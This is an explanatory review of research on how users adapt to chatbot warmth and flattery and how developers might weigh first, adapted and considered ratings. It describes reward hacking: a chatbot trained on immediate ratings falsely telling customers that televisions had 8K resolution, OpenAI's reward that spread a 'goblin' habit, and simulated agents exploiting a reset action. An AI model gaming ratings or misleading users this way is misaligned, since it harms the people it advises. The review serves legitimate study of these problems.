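A recent study by Akbulut and colleagues might be evidence that people come to want more warmth from chatbots. After discussing relationships with a chatbot for five days, participants were more likely to say it was acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from chatbots, and more willing to take the chatbot's advice. However, the study had no comparison group that stayed away from chatbots, and accepting that other people befriend a chatbot is different from wanting a warmer one.

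### Tired of the same phrases

People get tired of chatbots repeating themselves. *Bloom* (2025) describes a trial of Beebo, an AI coach designed to help people change their behavior. Participants often complained that it was wordy and repetitive, and many drifted toward one-word replies as it kept asking similar questions. The designers had tried to vary its notifications by showing the model the last ten and asking for something different, but some people still found them repetitive. This looks like satiation, although nobody compared Beebo with a coach that asked more varied questions.

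Complaints about ChatGPT are harder to interpret. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, some users canceled their subscriptions because the assistant kept telling them to take a breath or assuring them that they weren't broken. In March 2026 OpenAI released a model that used fewer such phrases (*GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). The users may have been tired of hearing the phrases, but they also said that the assistant treated them as if they were panicking when they only wanted information, which could annoy someone the first time it happened.

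OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare account of how a stock phrase spreads. After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175 percent more often than before, usually in playful metaphors. A single use could be charming, but the habit grew over several models and became hard to miss. The company traced it to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with this personality as in the rest of ChatGPT.

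A reward meant to encourage the nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, and some of the model's answers containing goblins were used to train later models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, its coding tool.

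The reward kept favoring goblins until employees and users complained and the company stepped in. If satiation were driving the training toward novelty, that reward should have fallen as people got sick of them. We would expect this persistence from a reward that scores each answer without accounting for how many goblins the user has already seen. The goblins also became more frequent over time, so people may have been reacting more to the increase than to the repetition.

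Wu and colleagues collected 28 online discussions and personal reviews of recent models. One person who used a DeepSeek model for roleplay reported recurring dialogue and praise over about 500 messages. Others said that newer models wrote more clearly than older ones. This sample can't show how common either experience is, and the review found few comparable measurements for the newest models. Styles clearly change between releases, but researchers have not tracked whether each one becomes less popular as people get used to it. When OpenAI announced GPT‑5.3 Instant, it said it was trying to keep ChatGPT's personality consistent and familiar, a goal that works against novelty.

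### How Google measured adaptation to advertisements

More than a decade ago, Google ran the kind of experiments that are missing for assistants. Its search engineers knew that extra ads could bring in more money at first, but suspected that people who saw poor ads would learn to ignore them. An ordinary test, in which one group sees extra ads and another does not, cannot isolate that learning. The groups' clicks differ mainly because they see different pages, and that difference changes with the season and with other updates.

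*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. One is to show both groups the same page after the test ends. If the people who used to see extra ads now click less than the others, their earlier experience must be the reason.

The other solution gives results while the test is still running. One group sees the extra ads every day. Each day, a new random sample of other users sees them for that day only. On any given day both groups see the same kind of page, but only the first has had time to get used to it.

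Google used this method on ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. People's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, roughly following the curve

$$C(t) = C_{\text{final}}\,\big(1 - e^{-kt}\big)$$

Here $C(t)$ is the change in willingness to click after time $t$, $C_{\text{final}}$ is the change once people have fully adjusted, and $k$ is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten changes. If half the adjustment happened in the first month, three quarters would have happened by the end of the second.

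The team's paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), found that the adjustment could go in either direction, depending on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked. Relevant ads that led to good pages made people more willing to click, and poor ads made them less willing. People were therefore learning how good the ads were, which is different from losing pleasure in something that is as good as ever.

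Google responded by cutting the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, though short-term tests might have favored more ads. A far-sighted assistant would likewise give fewer compliments.

### Which predictions hold up

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Successive models become more intense | Supported for warmth, but not for flattery |
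| Models become more intense even when most raters are new | Supported by the PRISM-X experiment, and consistent with the GPT-4o update |
| Experienced users prefer stronger praise or warmth than newcomers do | Barely tested, and the British trial points the other way |
| Styles change because people tire of them | People complain of repetition and styles change, but nobody has shown that satiation drives the changes |

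Assistants have become warmer, but there is no good evidence that users' adaptation caused this. Over-optimization can explain the trend with fewer assumptions, since it only requires new users to like warm answers. Adaptation may still contribute, because researchers have tested the prediction that would distinguish the two explanations less than any other.

Google's method could test whether getting used to warmth makes people want more of it. A company could give one group of users a warm assistant and another group a plain one for three months, then ask both to choose between the same pairs of answers. Some of the answers should be warmer than anything either group has seen. If the warm-assistant group chose those more often, that would be direct evidence that it does. If they preferred answers that were equally warm but in an unfamiliar style, satiation would be the better explanation.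 The PRISM-X data already allow a rougher test, because they record how often each person uses AI and which answers that person preferred.

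## Which rating should count: the first, the adapted or the considered one

The British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots shows how much the verdict on an assistant can depend on when people rate it. After the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, and that lead then shrank by about 0.36 points a session. The lead at session $n$ is therefore roughly

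$$L_n = 11 - 0.36\,(n-1)$$

At session 20, the last one in the trial, the formula gives a lead of 4.2 points. If the line continued, the lead would vanish at about session 32, in the seventh week of weekday use. A developer might instead care about people's enjoyment over the whole period and add up the leads from all the sessions so far:

$$T_n = 11n - 0.18\,n\,(n-1)$$

This running total would favor the warm chatbot until about session 62, in the thirteenth week. For the six weeks before that, people would find the cold chatbot more engaging every day, but the warm one would still have the higher total.

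Both dates are extrapolations that the trial cannot confirm. If the lead shrank by about 5 percent each session instead of by a fixed number of points, it would still be 2.2 points at session 32 and half a point at session 62. It would never reach zero, so the total would always favor the warm chatbots.

| What the developer counts | Lead of the warm chatbots |
|---|---|
| Engagingness, first session | 11 |
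| Engagingness, session 20 | 4 |
| Engagingness, session 40, if the straight line continued | −3 |
| Total engagingness over 20 sessions | 152 |
| Total engagingness over 80 sessions, if the straight line continued | −258 |
| Helpfulness, average over the month | 0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Interest in AI companionship after the month | 5.8 |

### Adding up moments

The running total follows an old idea about pleasure. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, imagine continuously plotting how good or bad each moment of an experience feels, and argue that the experience's value is the area under the curve. They derive this from three conditions: adding a neutral stretch of time should not change the total, improving any moment should never lower it, and replacing one stretch with a better one should raise it, whatever comes before or after. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective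 happiness*, defines a person's happiness over a period as the average of how its moments feel.

The method needs a scale that keeps its meaning and has a true zero, a state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Rescaling would violate the first requirement. The second doesn't matter when people use two assistants equally often, because the zero point cancels out, but otherwise it can change which one scores higher. Suppose someone has 30 sessions with a warm assistant and rates each at 60, or 20 sessions with a plain one and rates each at 70. If zero on the scale is neutral, the warm assistant scores higher, with 1,800 points to 1,400. If 50 is neutral, only the points above 50 count, and the plain assistant scores higher, with 400 to 300. A scale from "boring" to "engaging" has no obvious neutral point.

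Kahneman and colleagues also give early and late moments equal weight. They object that discounting the future favors actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms. For example, a company that counted each session 0.95 times as much as the one before would prefer the warm chatbots even if the straight line continued indefinitely. It would stop preferring them only if the weight were above about 0.97.

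### The case for first reactions

First ratings are easy to collect, and they come from people who have not yet got used to the assistant. A new user may notice at once that it rambles, or that it saves her an hour, while regular users take both for granted. People who use the assistant only once have only a first reaction to it.

But first ratings reward novelty that regular users will soon stop enjoying. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically train on, systematically overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behavior in the long run.

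Holding people to their first preferences can also harm them. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If he approved of unhealthy thought patterns then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them even though he would otherwise have come to question them. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that judged everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, permanently unhappy.

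### The case for ratings after repeated use

Someone who uses an assistant every weekday for a year has about 260 sessions with it. Ratings from people who have got used to the assistant describe most of those sessions better than ratings of the first one do.

But people also get used to losses, so someone who has adapted to a harm can rate it favorably. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen cannot believe that this person is doing well just because he is happy. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable, but holds that other things count too.

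Philosophers call preferences of this kind adaptive preferences, a term that comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016). In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster argues that the fox's preference cannot justify keeping the grapes from him, because he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he could not have them. This is an objection to the view that only satisfying wants matters, since on that view the fox loses nothing by going without grapes he no longer wants. Elster adds that if people's preferences could adapt without limit, they would be satisfied whatever we did, so we could not use their satisfaction to decide what to do. Similarly, if users could get fully used to any assistant, every assistant would receive the same adapted ratings, and a developer would learn nothing from them.

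*The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster used the idea narrowly, for an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. Other writers apply it to anyone who feels better than their circumstances warrant. The job applicant could fit that broader description without resembling the fox. If her assistant writes bland letters, she will get few interviews, come to expect few, and perhaps rate the assistant kindly because she has never seen what a better one could do.

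The British trial may contain a mild case of this, because people's ratings of the cold chatbots rose by 0.19 points a session. People may have come to see the merits of a plain style, or they may have stopped hoping for anything livelier. If a developer distrusted that rise and counted only the warm chatbots' decline of 0.17 points a session, the warm chatbots would keep their lead until about session 66 instead of session 32, and their running total would stay higher until about session 130.

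People often have good reasons to stop caring about something they once wanted, so getting used to less is not always a mistake. One way to check whether it was a mistake is to give them what they have learned to do without. If the applicant tries a better letter-writer for a few weeks and still prefers the old one, her preference doesn't depend on not knowing the alternative.

### The case for considered evaluations

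A person's considered evaluation of something can stay the same when her feelings about it change. Sen points out that someone can still value a thing after learning to be happy without it. He also shows that someone can enjoy things less over time while her preferences between them stay the same. A developer who tracked only her satisfaction could mistake a better version of an assistant for a worse one, which is another reason to ask for comparisons.

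In the trial, people judged the warm and cold chatbots about equally helpful throughout the month. A developer who counted only helpfulness would have had no reason to prefer one, whichever week they asked. But helpfulness ratings leave out enjoyment, and if two assistants are equally useful, the pleasant one is surely better.

A more serious objection is that people often can't know how useful an answer will be when they rate it. The applicant may think carefully about a letter and still not know how an employer will react to it. Her rating of its usefulness is a forecast, and the assistant's confident tone may have influenced it.

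People also make predictable mistakes when they look back on an experience. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds on one trial and 90 seconds on another. During the extra 30 seconds the water warmed by one degree, so it was still unpleasant but usually hurt less. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one. Similarly, colonoscopy patients' ratings of the whole procedure closely followed the average of their pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes (a correlation of 0.67), and had almost nothing to do with how long it took (0.03).

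These experiments covered short episodes in which people were passive, unlike a month of writing letters. Still, if people judge a month with an assistant by its best and last moments, an assistant could earn a good rating with one very flattering compliment and a warm goodbye. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an experience lasted and how good it was on average. A developer could similarly ask how many of the applicant's letters the assistant improved, and by how much.

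### The case for return visits

A return visit is harder to fake than a click because it takes time, and people can't rescale it as they can a rating. Return visits also reflect adaptation without a survey.

But people may return because they want an assistant, even if they like it less than before. Kahneman and his coauthors imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock each time, so he uses both equally often. Anyone who counted how often he used each toaster would conclude that he liked them equally.

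The British trial found a less extreme gap between use and benefit. People who discussed personal matters rated their chatbot 4.3 points less helpful, on average, than people who debated policy did. Yet they relied on it more, meaning that they acted on its advice or wished they could consult it between sessions. This difference in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, while their helpfulness ratings fell. Kirk and colleagues also found that people who felt sadder about the conversations ending were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A developer who rewarded return visits might therefore favor conversations that people found less and less helpful.

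### Choosing between them

None of these ratings is right for every purpose. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve, and concluded that each rule either rewards the system for influencing people in ways they might not want or makes it too cautious to be much use. One of the cautious rules requires that the person would rather have the system than not, both before and after any change in their preferences. For the applicant, this would rule out anything that pleased her on day one and annoyed her on day thirty, or the reverse. If her preferences at different times conflict strongly, the only system that meets the rule may be one that does nothing.

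A developer can do better by using different ratings for different decisions. It should judge whether the letters are good by the considered ratings of people who know what happened to the letters. It should choose the assistant's manner mostly by the ratings of people who have used it for weeks, because regular users have to live with that manner. First reactions help show what confuses newcomers. Return visits should not count as approval unless other measures show that people are benefiting.

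### Hindsight ratings

A developer can improve considered ratings by waiting until people know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided the wait by simulating the outcome. They trained small language models to advise customers in an online shop. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer, who might need a television with 8K resolution, had to ask about them. In ordinary training, a rater judged the chatbot at the end of the conversation. In what they call hindsight simulation, the rater judged the chatbot only after the customer had chosen a product and a larger language model had simulated whether the product met the customer's needs. The larger model also played the customer and the rater, so the training used no human ratings.

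Training on immediate ratings taught the chatbot to raise false hopes. Customers' satisfaction rose steadily during training while their real outcomes got worse. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated their satisfaction before and after learning whether the product met their needs. In the table, real benefit is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

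| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, although one gave much worse advice. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate. The model that produces them isn't given the chatbot's promises as input, so the chatbot gains nothing by promising more.

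Hindsight ratings correct mistaken expectations, which are a different problem from faded pleasure. Liang and colleagues simulated whether a television had the right resolution, not whether a customer grew bored with the chatbot. Simulation also suits shopping better than job applications, where the outcome depends on employers and other applicants. The researchers acknowledge that longer and more complicated consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

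To capture fading, a developer would have to ask real people again after a month. These delayed ratings mix the effects of a rising standard, desensitization and satiation. They also take a long time to collect, and many users won't answer. If the applicant is unhappy after thirty letters, it is hard to tell which replies caused it. A month also gives an assistant more time to change what its users want, and Carroll and colleagues warn that judging everything by a person's final preferences puts no limit on how a system may influence those preferences.

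### Raters with long exposure

Developers could also pay people to use an assistant for several weeks before they compare answers. Their choices would reflect a higher adaptation level and any desensitization, which a first-day rater's choices cannot. The British researchers paid participants £12 an hour, so twenty ten-minute conversations would cost about £40 per person, before bonuses and the time spent on questionnaires. A thousand raters would cost about £40,000, which is little for a large company, but a month is a long time to wait between versions of a model. The developer would also need new raters regularly, because people who had got used to one version would not be typical users of the next.

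Raters who are used to warm praise may prefer even warmer praise, and they may also have got used to the assistant's faults. Long exposure therefore does not guarantee that raters will prefer milder or better answers. It would be safer to collect comparisons from newcomers too and look at where the two groups disagree. The developer can be fairly confident in a blunt answer that both groups prefer, but has reason to investigate a lavish one that only the experienced users prefer before training on it.

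### Variety and pauses

Variety and breaks reduce satiation but do much less to counter a rising standard. An assistant could vary its openings or leave out the compliment most of the time. It could still give the applicant her letter right away, since only the praise would need to be less frequent.

The assistant would need to record what each user has already seen, which takes memory and somewhat reduces privacy. Variety could also hide a lack of substance. If the applicant is bored with compliments because they never improve her letters, her boredom is useful information. An assistant that kept her entertained with new compliments would get higher ratings without improving her letters.

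### Rewards that level off

A developer could also cap the reward for warmth, so that extra warmth beyond some point adds nothing. This would counter the escalation that a rising standard can cause, though it would not restore lost pleasure. A capped reward may also seem safe from exploitation, because a system can gain so little by exploiting it. Metoyer (2026) tested that assumption on simple simulated agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving*.

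In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Besides a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, it had three artificial needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5, grew slowly and fell when the agent satisfied it. The agent's total drive $D$ was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it began at 0.75. On each step the agent received a reward equal to the fall in its drive. Over a run of $T$ steps, these rewards add up to

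$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

because every intermediate value cancels and the drive cannot fall below zero. However often the agent satisfies its needs, it can't earn more than 0.75 in this way.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero but did not help with the task. Only 2 of 80 training runs with this action learned to reach the goal, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

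The agents failed even though they could have gotten more reward by reaching the goal. The most rewarding strategies that Metoyer found used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal, collecting more than twice as much reward as the trained agents did. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the reset made early learning too comfortable. An agent pressing buttons at random would reset its needs about 91 times in a full-length run and collect most of the capped reward, so the rare reward for reaching the goal may have had little influence on what it learned.

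The satisfaction signal helped when the agents could not tamper with it. In one comparison, agents learned the main task in all 20 runs with the signal and no reset, but in only 11 of 20 runs with just the reward for reaching the goal. Adding the reset cut the number to 1 of 20. Metoyer then penalized the agents each time they used the reset. A penalty of 0.01 raised the number only to 3 of 20, but a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20 of 20, although these agents learned more slowly than those without the reset. Metoyer had predicted that agents would mostly keep failing with the larger penalty.

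Compliments could work like the reset action. They might make the applicant feel good about her letter without improving it, so an assistant with a capped reward for satisfaction could reach the cap through mild praise and never learn to write better letters. A small penalty for each compliment might prevent this, but a large one would also discourage praise she deserved. This is only an analogy, because Metoyer used two small grid tasks, one learning algorithm and no human ratings. Metoyer also describes any link to language models as speculation.

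The cap would also have to cover a whole conversation or month, not just each compliment. When Metoyer gave agents a fixed bonus for every event, such as picking up a key, with no limit on the total, they picked up the key about 297 times per run. An assistant that got a small, fixed reward for each mild compliment would have a similar reason to keep adding compliments.
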